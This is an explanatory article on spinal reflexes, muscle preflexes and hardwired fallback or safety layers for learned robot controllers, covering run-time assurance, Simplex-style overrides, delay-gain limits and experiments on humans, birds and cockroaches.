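# Spinal reflexes, preflexes and hardwired fallback layers for AI controllers

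## What are reflexes, preflexes and fallback layers?

A reflex is a rapid, involuntary response that runs along a neural circuit from a sensor to a muscle. In a spinal reflex, that circuit passes through the spinal cord and does not need the brain. A preflex is the immediate mechanical response of an active muscle and its limb to a disturbance, before any nerve signal can change the muscle's activation. Some machines have a similar-looking part called a fallback layer, a separate mechanism that can replace or change the main controller's action when a safety condition is at risk of being violated. The main controller is now often a learned policy, meaning that it acquired its mapping from observations to actions through training.

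People stumble and so do legged robots, and a stumble involves nearly all of this machinery.

### A runner trips

When a runner catches a toe on a root, the foot stops, the body keeps moving, and some muscles of the caught leg lengthen when they should be shortening. Those muscles are already active, and stretching an active muscle makes it pull back harder at once, roughly as a spring and a shock absorber would. This response is the preflex, and it requires no sensing. Activation, the degree to which nerve signals have switched a muscle on, takes tens of milliseconds to change. The nervous system can therefore influence the preflex only beforehand, by activating the muscle more strongly so that it resists more.

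A reflex comes next. It starts in the muscle spindles, small sensors inside the muscle that respond to its length and to how fast it stretches. Their signals travel along sensory nerve fibres into the spinal cord and excite motor neurons, the nerve cells whose fibres run back to the muscle and make it contract. This path from spindle to spinal cord to muscle is called a reflex arc. In the simplest case, a single junction connects the sensory fibre to the motor neuron, and the muscle's activation starts to change before the brain has time to respond. A little later, the brain adds larger changes to the stride, such as lifting the foot over the root or setting it down early and landing on the other leg.

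Physiologists and engineers share a vocabulary for this. Reynaga and Azizi (2026), in *Mechanical control*, a review of how animals regulate movement, define feedforward control as a command that the nervous system prepares in advance and runs from start to finish without adjustment from the senses. Much of an undisturbed stride is close to that. Feedback control measures what actually happened and corrects the difference. The stretch reflex is feedback, and two numbers describe a good deal of its behaviour: its gain, which is how large a correction it makes for an error of a given size, and its delay. If *e* is the error, *K* the gain and *τ* the delay, the correction at time *t* is

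*u*(*t*) = −*K* · *e*(*t* − *τ*).

Delay limits how high the gain can be. Suppose a joint swings back and forth five times a second and the loop has a delay of a tenth of a second. A correction for a swing to the left then arrives when the joint is just as far to the right, and pushes it further right. In symbols, *e*(*t* − *τ*) equals −*e*(*t*), so the correction becomes +*K* · *e*(*t*), and raising the gain makes the swing worse. A loop with a long delay therefore needs a low gain. For the same reason, a crude response with no delay can be worth having underneath a more sophisticated response with a long one. Reynaga and Azizi make roughly this argument for mechanical control.

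### A robot trips

Now a humanoid robot walks along a pavement and catches its foot on a kerb. Its learned policy is a neural network. The inputs are the robot's joint angles and speeds, the rotation of its body and the walking speed that someone has commanded. The outputs, in the usual arrangement that Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe, are target positions for the joints. A much simpler motor controller turns the targets into torques. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoco*, give the rule for their humanoid, in essence:

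torque = *K*ₚ · (target angle − actual angle) − *K*d · (joint speed).

*K*ₚ is a gain in the sense above, and *K*d damps the motion. When the kerb stops the foot, the actual angle departs from the target and the torque changes at the motor controller's next update, even though the policy has not yet produced a new target. The joint behaves like a damped spring, much as the runner's muscle did, but its response comes from an electronic feedback loop, while the muscle's resistance involves no signal loop. A lightly geared motor that gives way when the ground pushes back, or a spring between the gears and the joint, is a closer hardware counterpart to the preflex.

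According to Frey and colleagues, motor controllers typically update 200 to 1,000 times a second, locomotion policies 50 to 200 times, and planning and navigation fewer than 30 times. If a policy updates 50 times a second, a collision signal can wait 20 milliseconds for the next update. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid that delay on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Touch-sensitive patches detect the first faint sign of an impact, a solver computes a pose that draws the struck part away, and the command reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds without passing through the policy. The system is a fair engineering counterpart to a reflex arc and also meets the definition of a fallback layer.

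Most fallback layers divide more clearly into a monitor, which determines when to intervene, and a backup controller, a simple controller that then acts. For the tripping robot, the monitor might compare the torso's tilt and turning speed with limits, and the backup controller might bend the knees and lower the body. The intervention should end in a safe state, a condition the system can enter and stay in without harm.

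A monitor has to look ahead so that it can intervene while harm is still avoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on such mechanisms, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but no available action can prevent a crash. The monitor must therefore check whether a proposed action is viable, meaning that the system will still be safe after it and the backup controller will still be able to keep it safe.

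Some machines have an obvious safe state. A car can pull off the road and stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air but can circle at a safe height. A humanoid in mid-stride has no obvious safe state, because cutting the power makes it fall over. Frey and colleagues list defining safe states as an open problem in legged robotics.

### Fast, fixed, and having priority

People usually think of a reflex as a loop with three properties. It is fast, meaning that it completes its correction early enough to matter. It is fixed, meaning that it isn't learned. It also has priority, meaning that when commands conflict, the reflex's command reaches the muscle. People who recommend "reflexes" for robots often have all three properties in mind without saying so.

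Physiologists have had trouble defining "reflex". In *What do reflex and voluntary mean?*, Prochazka, Clarac, Loeb and colleagues (2000) tried to agree on a definition, but the five of them ended with five different analyses. One difficulty was that the attributes people associate with reflexes, such as being innate, predictable and impossible to suppress, do not always occur together. People can partly control even a blink or a knee jerk, which are among the most reflexive behaviours.

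Each property can occur without the other two. System 0, the bottom layer of the humanoid control system in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, is fast, issuing joint commands 1,000 times a second. It is not fixed, because it is a neural network trained on human motion data, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It also doesn't have priority, because it tracks joint targets produced by a slower network above it.

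Hunger is an example of a response that is fixed but neither fast nor dominant. Nobody has to learn it, it builds over hours, and a person on a diet repeatedly overrides it. But Prochazka and colleagues point out that drives of this kind eventually become irresistible. A response's priority can therefore depend on the size of the error.

Auto GCAS, a system fitted to F-16 fighters, illustrates only the question of which controller has priority. It rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot has priority over the system, even though the pilot's skill is learned and human reactions are slower than a flight computer's. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for the system include that the pilot can interrupt the recovery manoeuvre and can turn the system off.

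A system can also have two of the properties without the third, which causes a good deal of confusion. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a learned policy issues commands 100 times a second to a hand-designed controller that updates 500 times a second. The lower controller is fast and fixed, and it sits where a spinal cord would in a diagram. But it carries out the policy's commands and has no authority to refuse them on safety grounds, so its presence doesn't prove that the robot has a safety layer. Spinal reflexes don't fit the three properties perfectly either, because the nervous system can adjust them.

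### Four ways to act on a command

"Overrides" is too imprecise a word for what a lower layer does to the command from above. Here, *p* is the command the policy proposes and *u* is the command that reaches the motors.

The lower layer can add to the command, so that *u* = *p* + *r*, where *r* is the reflex's contribution. Motor neurons work broadly like this, since signals from the brain and from spinal circuits converge on them. Wang and colleagues chose addition for their humanoid because the robot depends on its policy for balance while it pulls a limb away. The weakness of addition is that training has shaped the policy to cancel departures from the intended pose, including reflexes. The policy's next output therefore tends to contain something close to −*r*, which partly undoes the protective movement. To counter this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the reflex's displacement from the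 joint positions that enter the policy, added it back to the policy's output, and rewarded the policy during training for staying close to the action it would have produced without the reflex.

Limiting keeps the policy's commands within bounds. The simplest limiter is a clamp, which, if commands must lie between −1 and 1, passes 0.4 unchanged and turns 3 into 1. A safety filter is more refined. It leaves a safe proposal unchanged and alters an unsafe one as little as safety requires, for instance by choosing the action nearest to *p* that keeps the system safe.

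Replacement discards *p* and sends the backup controller's command for as long as the intervention lasts. The standard form is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one near a safety limit. Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command with its own roll and pull-up. Fu and colleagues mention a cruder case, a hardware protection mechanism that sometimes activates after someone kicks their robot and ends the policy's control. Replacement is easy to reason about because only the backup controller matters while it lasts, but that controller must then do everything the situation demands, including keeping balance.

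Finally, the command from above can instead switch the lower layer off, so that *u* = *p* whatever the layer would have done. The off switch in the F-16 is one example. Auto GCAS must also stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft has to fly close to the ground or to another aircraft. The off switch is consistent with the priorities of Auto GCAS's designers, who ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance.

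A single system can do several of these things. Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's command, and the pilot can switch Auto GCAS off, so which one overrides the other depends on the circumstances.

### The design question

Hobbs and colleagues describe a fallback layer as a function that takes the current state of the system and the action proposed by the main controller, and returns the action that the system carries out. Its first priority is to keep the system safe and, subject to that, it stays as close to the proposed action as possible. The design question is then whether, for a given machine, policy and hazard, adding such a function reduces total harm compared with running the policy alone and with spending the same effort on improving the policy. If it does, the remaining questions are which of the three properties the layer should have, in which of the four ways it should act, and who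 or what may alter it or turn it off.

"Total harm" must include harm caused by the layer itself. A false activation, an intervention when there was no danger, can cause an accident. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both the policy and its fallback. If a policy and its monitor read the same broken sensor, the monitor offers no protection against that fault. A fault can also make the layer itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that Auto GCAS must not respond to a failed navigation unit by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground.

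The scheme assumes that engineers can separate safety from the rest of the task. This is nearly true for an aircraft heading towards a hillside but much less true for a walking robot, because keeping its balance is both the safety requirement and most of the task.

Animals with slow nerves run over rough ground, which shows that a slow, adaptable controller on top of quick local responses can work. Engineers can also take design ideas from biology. One is to set a limb's stiffness before the disturbance arrives. Another, which Wang and colleagues borrowed explicitly, is to let a local withdrawal happen first and leave the longer retreat to the slower controller.

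The use of spinal reflexes in animals cannot prove that engineers should copy the arrangement, because animals and robots face different constraints. Reynaga and Azizi report sensorimotor delays of 10 to 500 milliseconds in animals. Thicker nerve fibres conduct faster, but fewer of them fit in a nerve. Robot wiring has no comparable trade-off, and the robotics company Figure runs a learned network at a speed that once required hand-written code. A robot might therefore not need a spinal cord if speed were the only reason to have one.

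The strongest engineering reason for a separate layer is that it gives engineers a small part of the system to trust, which has little to do with speed. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for autonomous vehicles, explains that a safety controller simpler than the main controller can provide this if it can veto the main controller's outputs. Evolution kept whatever let enough animals survive and breed, a much lower standard than people apply to a car. The stretch reflex also works continuously, in ordinary steps as well as in stumbles, whereas a monitor waits for an emergency. The brain learns to move with the reflex in place from the beginning of life.

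## How does a body correct a stumble before the brain can respond?

A body corrects a stumble in stages. The preflex acts immediately, the spinal cord adds a correction from about 20 milliseconds, the brain contributes from about 50, and deliberate action starts after about 100.

### The first tenth of a second

These timings come mainly from experiments on the human arm, in which a motor suddenly displaces the arm while electrodes record the electrical activity of its muscles. *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* (Kurtzer, 2015) reviews this work. The first burst, called the short-latency response, appears 20 to 45 milliseconds after the displacement. Only spinal circuits can act that early. The long-latency response follows at around 50 to 100 milliseconds. Voluntary reactions begin at 100 milliseconds at the earliest and often later.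 Leg muscles show the same sequence, although the relative sizes of the responses vary.

The stages overlap because the spinal circuits keep working after slower pathways join in. The long-latency response combines spinal activity with signals from the motor cortex, which sends movement commands, and from the reticular formation in the brainstem. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, adjusts the size of this response.

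The long-latency response uses more information than the short-latency response. In experiments that Kurtzer describes, a robot applied a force at either the shoulder or the elbow. Because a force at one joint also affects the other, the researchers could choose forces that bent the shoulder by the same amount and stretched the same shoulder muscle equally. The short-latency response in that muscle was identical in both cases, but the long-latency response was larger when the force acted at the shoulder, where the muscle could oppose it directly. In another test, the robot loaded both joints so that only the elbow moved. The shoulder muscle did not stretch and had no short-latency response, but its long-latency activity still rose or fell to oppose the force on the shoulder.

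A muscle's short-latency response depends on how that muscle is stretched, which can be a poor guide to what the body needs. If a platform slides backwards under a standing person, the body tips forward and the calf muscles stretch. If the platform tilts so that the toes rise, the calf muscles stretch in much the same way. Resisting the stretch helps the person balance in the first case but tips them over backwards in the second. The long-latency responses of the ankle muscles differ between the two cases.

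All these times refer to electrical activity, and movement comes later. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, split the total sensorimotor delay of a stretch reflex into six parts: the times taken to detect the stretch, conduct the signal along the nerves, cross the junction in the spinal cord, cross the junction between nerve and muscle, start the contraction and build up force.

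Even then, the limb has only started to move. The muscles need more time to bring it to its new position, a delay that Mohamed Thangal and Donelan call the inertial delay. For a simple swinging limb, this delay varies with the inverse square root of the muscle's torque, so doubling the torque shortens the movement by only about 30%.

### Why a delayed correction has to be gentle

A loop with a long delay needs a low gain, as in the earlier example of the swinging joint. A small equation gives the limit. Let *x* be the error, such as the distance between a foot and the place where it should be. Suppose that a controller moves the foot back at a speed proportional to the error, but that its measurement of the error is *T* seconds old:

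*x*′(*t*) = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*).

Here *x*′ is the rate at which the error changes and *k* is the gain, in units of "per second". Any positive gain removes the error if there is no delay, and a higher gain removes it sooner. With a delay, too high a gain makes the foot overshoot its target, and an even higher gain makes each overshoot larger than the one before.

At the limit of stability, the overshoots neither grow nor shrink, and the error oscillates as *x*(*t*) = cos(*ωt*). Its rate of change is −*ω* sin(*ωt*), and the right-hand side of the equation is −*k* cos(*ωt* − *ωT*). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match when *ωT* = π/2 and *k* = *ω*. The correction is therefore stable only while *kT* is below π/2, or about 1.57.

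The gain must stay below about 52 per second if the delay is 0.03 seconds, roughly that of a fast spinal response, and below about 16 per second if the delay is 0.1 seconds, around the earliest voluntary reaction. A gain of 20 would settle the foot with the shorter delay but make it swing more and more widely with the longer one.

An animal placing a foot can't use this whole range, because at the higher gains the foot would swing around its target for several cycles. The foot avoids overshooting only if *kT* is at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37, which limits the gain to about 12 per second for the shorter delay and 3.7 per second for the longer one. At those gains, removing 98% of the error after a sudden disturbance takes about six and a half delays, or 0.2 seconds for the shorter delay and 0.65 seconds for the longer one.

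Real reflexes behave as the equation predicts. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which researchers lengthened the delay in a reflex that controls a stick insect's leg joint. As the delay grew, the leg developed a tremor.

### Body size

A larger animal has longer nerves, so its feedback takes longer, but it also takes longer to swing a leg or fall over. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues built a computer model to test whether feedback is quick enough for land mammals of any size, from 1 gram to 10 tonnes.

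The researchers treated the front leg as a pendulum hanging from the shoulder. After a trip, the shoulder muscles had to swing it through 30 degrees and stop it there. A feedback controller set the muscle torque from the leg's position and speed, both measured one sensorimotor delay earlier. For each animal, the researchers searched for the gains that brought the leg to its target fastest without overshooting. They counted the movement as finished once the leg stayed within 2% of the full distance.

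For comparison, they gave the same leg a feedforward command that completed the movement as fast as any neural command could. After the same initial delay, the muscles pulled with full force in one direction, then with full force in the other to brake, without using any further sensory information.

The results follow power laws in body mass *M*, in kilograms. In milliseconds, the sensorimotor delay is about 31*M*^0.21, the feedback response takes 199*M*^0.21 and the feedforward response 62*M*^0.24. The time available, for which they used the duration of a leg swing at top sprinting speed, is 148*M*^0.17. For three body masses these formulas give the following times:

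| Body mass | Sensorimotor delay | Swing time available | Feedback response | Feedforward response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 31 ms | 148 ms | 199 ms | 62 ms |
| 70 kg | 76 ms | 305 ms | 485 ms | 172 ms |
| 1,000 kg | 132 ms | 479 ms | 848 ms | 325 ms |

The feedback response takes longer than the swing in every row, by about a third at 1 kilogram and by more than three-quarters at 1,000 kilograms. The feedforward response fits comfortably, although it also takes up more of the available time in bigger animals. The 70-kilogram row describes a four-legged mammal, not a person. Its delay is longer than the 20 to 45 milliseconds Kurtzer gives for the arm, partly because it includes the time the muscle takes to build up force.

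Delay limits feedback more than muscle strength does. The feedback controllers never came near the force that the muscles could produce, except in the largest animals in a second task, described below. When Mohamed Thangal and colleagues removed the limit on force in a simplified version of the model without gravity, the fastest response still took about seven times as long as the delay. In that version, the best gain on the position error is proportional to the limb's inertia divided by the square of the delay, so doubling the delay cuts the best gain to a quarter, however strong the animal is.

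The second task was to recover from a push while standing. Feedback again took longer than the animal would take to fall to the ground, at every size. For animals above about a tonne, even the feedforward response was too slow.

The model doesn't rule out a useful role for reflexes in a stumble. Its feedforward command also begins with a sensed trip and includes the same sensorimotor delay. A reflex could trigger a prepared movement of this kind, such as lifting the foot over whatever caught it. In the model, the correction that comes too late is a continuous one that a simple controller steers with old measurements.

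The model is also idealised, and its simplifications do not all favour the same type of control. The feedforward controller is given perfect information about the limb and the target, and its muscles switch instantly from full force in one direction to full force in the other. When Mohamed Thangal and colleagues increased the movement from 30 to 180 degrees, the feedforward response took about two-thirds longer at a given body mass, while the feedback response hardly changed.

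The feedback controller makes no predictions, but a nervous system can partly make up for a delay by estimating where the body is now from where it was a moment ago. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned, with training, to stay upright in a robotic balance simulator that delayed their sensory feedback by up to 400 milliseconds, on top of the 100 to 160 milliseconds of delay already present in human balance. The limit on a simple controller therefore doesn't apply to everything the brain can do. Prediction doesn't help much in the first few tens of milliseconds after a trip, however, because it can't account for a root that the runner hasn't yet noticed.

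The deadline is also debatable. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan, who used the same benchmark in their earlier work, thought it unlikely that an animal must complete its correction in exactly one sprinting swing. It might have less time, or it might spread the recovery over several steps. A walking animal has more time. Reynaga and Azizi put the swing of a walking dog's leg at 300 to 600 milliseconds. The power law predicts a feedback response of about 400 milliseconds for a 30-kilogram dog, so feedback alone could be enough for the slower swings in that range.

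For a fast stumble, the most important thing the model leaves out is the preflex. The simulated muscles produce whatever torque the controller commands, even when they are suddenly stretched.

### How an active muscle resists a stretch

Ian Brown, Stephen Scott and Gerald Loeb introduced the term "preflex" in 1995 for a response that begins in the muscle fibre. The fibre contains filaments of two proteins, actin and myosin. Small heads on the myosin attach to the actin and pull, and each attachment is a cross-bridge. When nerve signals activate the fibre more strongly, more cross-bridges form. If something then stretches the fibre, the cross-bridges already attached stretch like springs, and the force rises steeply. This effect, called short-range stiffness, lasts only for a small stretch, after which cross-bridges begin to tear loose and the force rises less steeply.

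Two other properties shape the force from then on. The first is the force-velocity relation. At a given activation, a fibre produces more force while being stretched than at constant length, and less while shortening. This works somewhat like a door damper, which resists fast movement more than slow movement and absorbs energy. The second is the force-length relation. A fibre produces its greatest active force at one particular length, so a shorter fibre gets stronger as it stretches toward that length, behaving more like a spring.

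A common simplification, the Hill-type muscle model, multiplies these effects together:

force = activation × maximum force × length factor × velocity factor.

Suppose a muscle can produce at most 1,000 newtons, and a hard landing raises the product of the length and velocity factors from 1 to 1.5. At an activation of 0.1, the force rises from 100 to 150 newtons. At 0.3, it rises from 300 to 450, so the same landing produces three times the extra resistance. Because activation changes slowly, the extra resistance depends on how active the muscle already was when the foot landed. The basic Hill-type model leaves out short-range stiffness, which matters when researchers compare the model with real fibres.

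Araz, Weidner and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Muscle preflex response to perturbations in locomotion*, using nine fibres from a leg muscle of one rat. They first simulated a person hopping on level ground, up a 5-centimetre step, and down a 5-centimetre step. A motor then stretched each fibre as the simulation predicted for the first 30 milliseconds after landing, before any reflex could change the muscle's force. The researchers had removed the fibres' membranes, which let them set the activation at 5, 15 or 25% with different calcium solutions.

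At first, the force rose the same way in all three landings. Once the fibres had stretched by about 2% of their optimal length, the curves separated, and the faster stretch of the step down produced more force. The fibres also absorbed more energy in the step down than in the step up, which is useful because a hopper who drops further has more energy to lose. The difference was clear at 15 and 25% activation but not statistically significant at 5%.

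Most of the difference between the landings came from how far the fibres stretched. A harder landing stretches the muscle further in the same 30 milliseconds, so it absorbs more energy. The damper-like effect of velocity explained less than Araz and colleagues had expected. When they repeated the stretches 80 times more slowly, which removed nearly all of that effect, the fibres absorbed almost the same amount of energy. Higher activation increased both the short-range stiffness and the energy absorbed, which supports the idea that an animal can tune its preflexes in advance.

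The Hill-type model predicted the absorbed energy quite well but got wrong how the force changed over time. Its predicted force showed neither the steep initial rise nor the later separation between the landings.

The experiment used fibres from a single animal, without tendons, at 12 °C. The motor imposed the same stretch regardless of the force the fibre produced. In a real leg, a stiffer muscle would slow the knee as it bends, which would change how the muscle is stretched.

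In *Muscle prestimulation tunes velocity preflex in simulated perturbed hopping*, Izzi, Mo and colleagues (2023) let muscle and movement affect each other, though only in a simulation. Their hopper had an 80-kilogram body, a two-segment leg and one muscle that straightened the knee. They raised or lowered the ground without warning and measured how much of the resulting change in energy the muscle offset within 30 milliseconds of landing.

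When the nerve signal to the muscle stayed constant over this period, the muscle compensated for only 15% of the extra energy from a 10-centimetre drop. When the signal instead started to rise 54 milliseconds before the expected landing and kept rising on a fixed schedule, the muscle compensated for 68%. Recordings of human knee muscles around landing show a similar rise.

If the ground is lower than expected, the foot lands later. The signal to the muscle rises on a fixed schedule, so by then the muscle is more active and resists more strongly. The improvement therefore did not require the hopper to sense the drop.

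The same schedule fails when the ground is higher than expected, because the foot lands before the muscle has had much time to activate. On a step up of 5 centimetres, the muscle was relaxed for almost the whole 30 milliseconds and did nothing useful to compensate, whereas with the constant signal it had compensated for 19% of the change. The two versions also differed in their normal hopping, with one rising 10.6 centimetres and the other 5.2, so the increase from 15 to 68% doesn't measure the effect of the rising signal alone. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the preflex as purely passive, because the muscle's mechanics had a large effect in this model only when a suitable command had arrived beforehand.

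### A bird and a hidden drop

Guinea fowl are good runners, and researchers can record the force, length and electrical activity of their leg muscles while they run. *Understanding the Agility of Running Birds* (Daley, 2018) reviews experiments in which the birds ran along a track with a hole in it. Opaque tissue paper hid the hole, which was 8 centimetres deep, about 40% of the length of a bird's leg. The foot broke through the paper and landed on the floor below.

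During the step into the hole, the peak force in one of the calf muscles was 81% lower than in a normal step, although the muscle's electrical activity, and so the command it received, was about the same. As the foot went through the paper, it met little resistance and the muscle shortened quickly, which reduced the force it could produce. Once the foot reached the floor, the bird's weight stretched the muscle, which absorbed energy and offset part of the speed the bird had gained in the fall. A preflex can thus reduce a muscle's force as well as increase it. Here the reduction helped, because a normal push-off would have added energy when the bird already had too much.

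The timing of the leg's swing also contributed. A running bird starts to swing its leg backwards just before the foot lands, at a rate that changes little from stride to stride. When the ground is lower than expected, the leg swings further before it touches down and so lands at a steeper angle, which limits the change in the load on the leg. A leg that swings back too fast may miss the ground after a large drop, making the bird fall, while one that swings too slowly lands safely but takes a heavier load and is more likely to be injured. Daley reports that guinea fowl use a rate in between. As with the simulated hopper, a command on a fixed rhythm produces a different landing when the ground is at a different height.

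Birds that met a visible drop for the first time slowed down and stumbled more than birds that ran into a hidden one. After practice, they kept up their speed and relied on the mechanics of the leg, much as they had with the hidden drop.

When the birds stepped up onto an obstacle, the calf muscle was longer as it built up force, and it produced more force and did more work. Its electrical activity also increased, probably through short-latency reflexes. Because the muscle's mechanics and the reflex both increased the force, force measurements alone would not have shown that a nerve signal was involved.

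### A cockroach and a small cannon

One experiment tried to knock a running cockroach, *Blaberus discoidalis*, off course before its nervous system could respond. Researchers bolted a small cannon to each insect's back, made from a plastic tube loaded with gunpowder and a steel ball. The cannon weighed 1.3 grams and the insect about 2.7. As the cockroach ran past high-speed cameras, a spark fired the ball out to one side, and the recoil pushed the insect the other way. The push lasted less than 10 milliseconds and raised the insect's sideways speed to almost ten times its normal maximum.

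The sideways speed began to fall an average of 13 milliseconds after the start of the push and returned to its normal range after 27. In nearly half of the usable trials, the insect recovered before taking another step. The rhythm of its legs did not change measurably.

A reflex would have had only a few milliseconds to detect the push, choose a response and signal the muscles. The muscles of *Blaberus* need almost 10 milliseconds to start producing force after a nerve signal reaches them, and about 36 to reach their peak. Even in the American cockroach, a smaller and quicker species, the fastest reflex that researchers had measured took 14 milliseconds from stimulus to movement.

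The insect's movement also looked mechanical. A simple spring-and-damper model accounted for about three-quarters of the acceleration during recovery. The best-fitting spring had a stiffness of 15 newtons per metre, close to the 16 that the researchers had predicted from ordinary running. The legs apparently resisted the push with their usual stiffness.

The timing is good evidence for a preflex, but the researchers did not record the muscles' electrical activity, so they could not rule out a very fast reflex. Only 11 of 237 firings met their criteria for analysis, and nine of those gave a usable recovery time. The insects recovered within a step on soft wood, which their claws could grip, but not on smooth surfaces.

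A later experiment, *Neuromechanical response of musculo-skeletal structures in cockroaches during rapid running* (Sponberg and Full, 2008), did record the muscles as the same species ran over very uneven ground. The recordings came from a pair of leg muscles that a single fast motor neuron controls. Each signal from this neuron produces one large electrical spike in the muscles, so the researchers could read the command from the number and timing of the spikes.

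Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrian* describes cockroaches running over obstacles up to three times as high as their hips. The obstacles jolted their bodies repeatedly, but the researchers detected no change in the commands to the muscles they recorded or in the precise coordination of the legs. They can't rule out changes in other muscles, but the insects evidently crossed difficult ground without a new command for every bump.

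Larger obstacles did change the commands. The number of spikes and the rhythm of the legs changed during a few very large disturbances and when a leg failed to touch the ground for a whole step. A preflex needs a load to work against, so a leg hanging in the air needs a new command from the nervous system to reach a foothold.

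## Are spinal reflexes fixed, and do they override learned movement?

The claims that spinal reflexes are fixed and that they override learned movement both need qualification. The basic reflex circuit is inborn, but experience changes how strongly it responds. A reflex signal reaches the muscle before the brain can respond to a disturbance, but the nervous system has usually set the reflex's strength in advance, sometimes close to zero. The two claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other.

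### How the nervous system adjusts a reflex

Anyone who thinks of a reflex as hardwired is treating its gain as a constant. In animals, several mechanisms change it.

The simplest involves the motor neurons, each of which fires only when its combined inputs exceed a threshold. If the brain is already driving a muscle, many of its motor neurons are near that threshold, so the same signal from the spindles makes more of them fire. Physiologists call this automatic gain scaling. Signals that inhibit the motor neurons have the opposite effect.

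Presynaptic inhibition acts on the sensory fibre instead. Other neurons reduce the amount of chemical transmitter that the fibre releases onto the motor neuron with each impulse. The motor neuron stays just as sensitive to its other inputs, so the nervous system can weaken a reflex without weakening the brain's commands to the same muscle.

The sensor, called the muscle spindle, is adjustable too. Each spindle contains small muscle fibres, and a separate set of nerve cells, the gamma motor neurons, makes them contract. This changes how strongly the spindle responds to a stretch but adds almost nothing to the muscle's force.

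Some of the signals that determine a reflex's size come from the brainstem. In *The locus coeruleus directs sensory-motor reflex amplitude across environmental contexts*, mice's muscles responded less to a sideways push when researchers used light to silence the lateral vestibular nucleus, a balance centre in the brainstem.

Much of the evidence on reflex strength comes from the H-reflex, the electrically evoked counterpart of the stretch reflex. An electrode on the skin stimulates the sensory fibres in a nerve, the signal travels to the spinal cord, and the muscle contracts. The pulse also excites some motor fibres directly, which produces an earlier burst in the muscle. Researchers keep that burst the same size so that the stimulus stays consistent. If the H-reflex still changes, the cause is probably in the spinal cord. It can't be in the muscle spindles, because the pulse bypasses them.

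### The calf reflex during a step

The soleus, a large calf muscle, points the foot downwards. When the foot is on the ground, a stretch reflex in this muscle helps support the body and push it forward. The same contraction while the leg is swinging would push the toes towards the ground and could trip the walker.

Thompson, Mrachacz-Kersting and colleagues (2019), in *Modulation of soleus stretch reflexes during walking*, tested this reflex in nine uninjured people and nine people with an old, incomplete spinal cord injury, meaning some connections with the brain survived. All the injured participants had spasticity, which involves exaggerated stretch reflexes. While participants walked on a treadmill, the researchers either stimulated the nerve behind the knee or used a motorised joint to bend the ankle suddenly by about 6 degrees. They did this in each of eight equal parts of the step.

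In the uninjured walkers, the H-reflex was large in the middle of the stance phase, when the foot was on the ground, and almost vanished in the swing phase. On average it was 99.5% smaller at its lowest point in the step than at its peak, and the short-latency response to a real stretch was 96% smaller. So the nervous system suppresses this reflex almost completely and then restores it in every step.

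The brain may not control all of this switching. Thompson and colleagues think that presynaptic inhibition generated below the brainstem probably causes the changes within a step. They attribute a more general weakening, from standing to walking to running, to presynaptic inhibition controlled by the brain. The muscle's own activity also matters. In the uninjured group, ordinary soleus activity accounted for 84% of the variation in the H-reflex over the step, although this correlation can't separate gain scaling from presynaptic inhibition that rises and falls at the same times.

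In the injured participants, the H-reflex and the short-latency stretch response stayed large in the middle and late swing. One participant's short-latency response measured 69 microvolts at a point in the swing where uninjured people produced less than 2.5. When the motor bent the ankle late in the swing, all nine had new or stronger clonus, a rhythmic series of contractions (here five to eight a second), in the following step. The clonus replaced the smooth push that normally moves the body forward.

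The injured group's problem was mainly timing. The two groups had H-reflexes of similar size while standing. Stimulating the nerve late in the stance phase produced a larger H-reflex than stimulating it late in the swing phase, but only the late-swing reflex set off clonus. The long-latency response, which may pass through the brain, rose and fell almost normally over the step.

These results are the best available evidence of how a spinal reflex behaves without proper regulation, but the injured participants differed from the comparison group in other ways. They walked more slowly (0.62 metres per second against 0.91), six of the nine took medication for spasticity, and their injuries had also weakened other pathways. The sudden stretches were faster than those of normal walking, though Thompson and colleagues point out that people with such injuries often catch their toes, which could have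 a similar effect.

### Standing near an edge

People also reduce the calf reflex when standing becomes harder, which is surprising if the reflex is meant for emergencies. In *Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance*, Le Mouel and Brette (2019) collected earlier measurements of the soleus H-reflex. The reflex was about 19% smaller when people faced the edge of a raised platform, 20% smaller when they stood on a narrow support and 24% smaller when they closed their eyes.

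Le Mouel and Brette object to the usual explanation, that the cortex takes over from the spinal cord, because the cortex responds later. If the early spinal correction is weaker, the body falls further before the cortex acts, and the fall is then harder for the cortex to correct.

They propose that people stiffen their ankles by tensing opposing muscles and then need less gain. Their model treats the body as a pole balanced on the ankle. If *θ* is the lean away from balance, then

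*θ*″(*t*) = *θ*(*t*)/*T*² − *p* · *θ*(*t* − *τ*) − *d* · *θ*′(*t* − *τ*).

The first term describes the fall, and the other two are delayed corrections for position and speed, with gains *p* and *d*. The time *T* = √(*J*/(*mgL* − *k*)) describes how slowly the body falls, where *J* is the body's inertia, *mgL* is the tipping effect of its weight and *k* is the stiffness of the ankles.

The growing part of the fall increases by a factor of exp(*τ*/*T*) before the correction arrives. Le Mouel and Brette use a delay *τ* of 0.14 seconds, which includes the time the muscle needs to build up force. With no ankle stiffness, *T* is about 0.32 seconds and the factor is 1.55. With half the stiffness needed to hold the body up unaided, the factor falls to 1.36. A body that falls more slowly needs a smaller correction, so it will overshoot and sway if it keeps its old gain.

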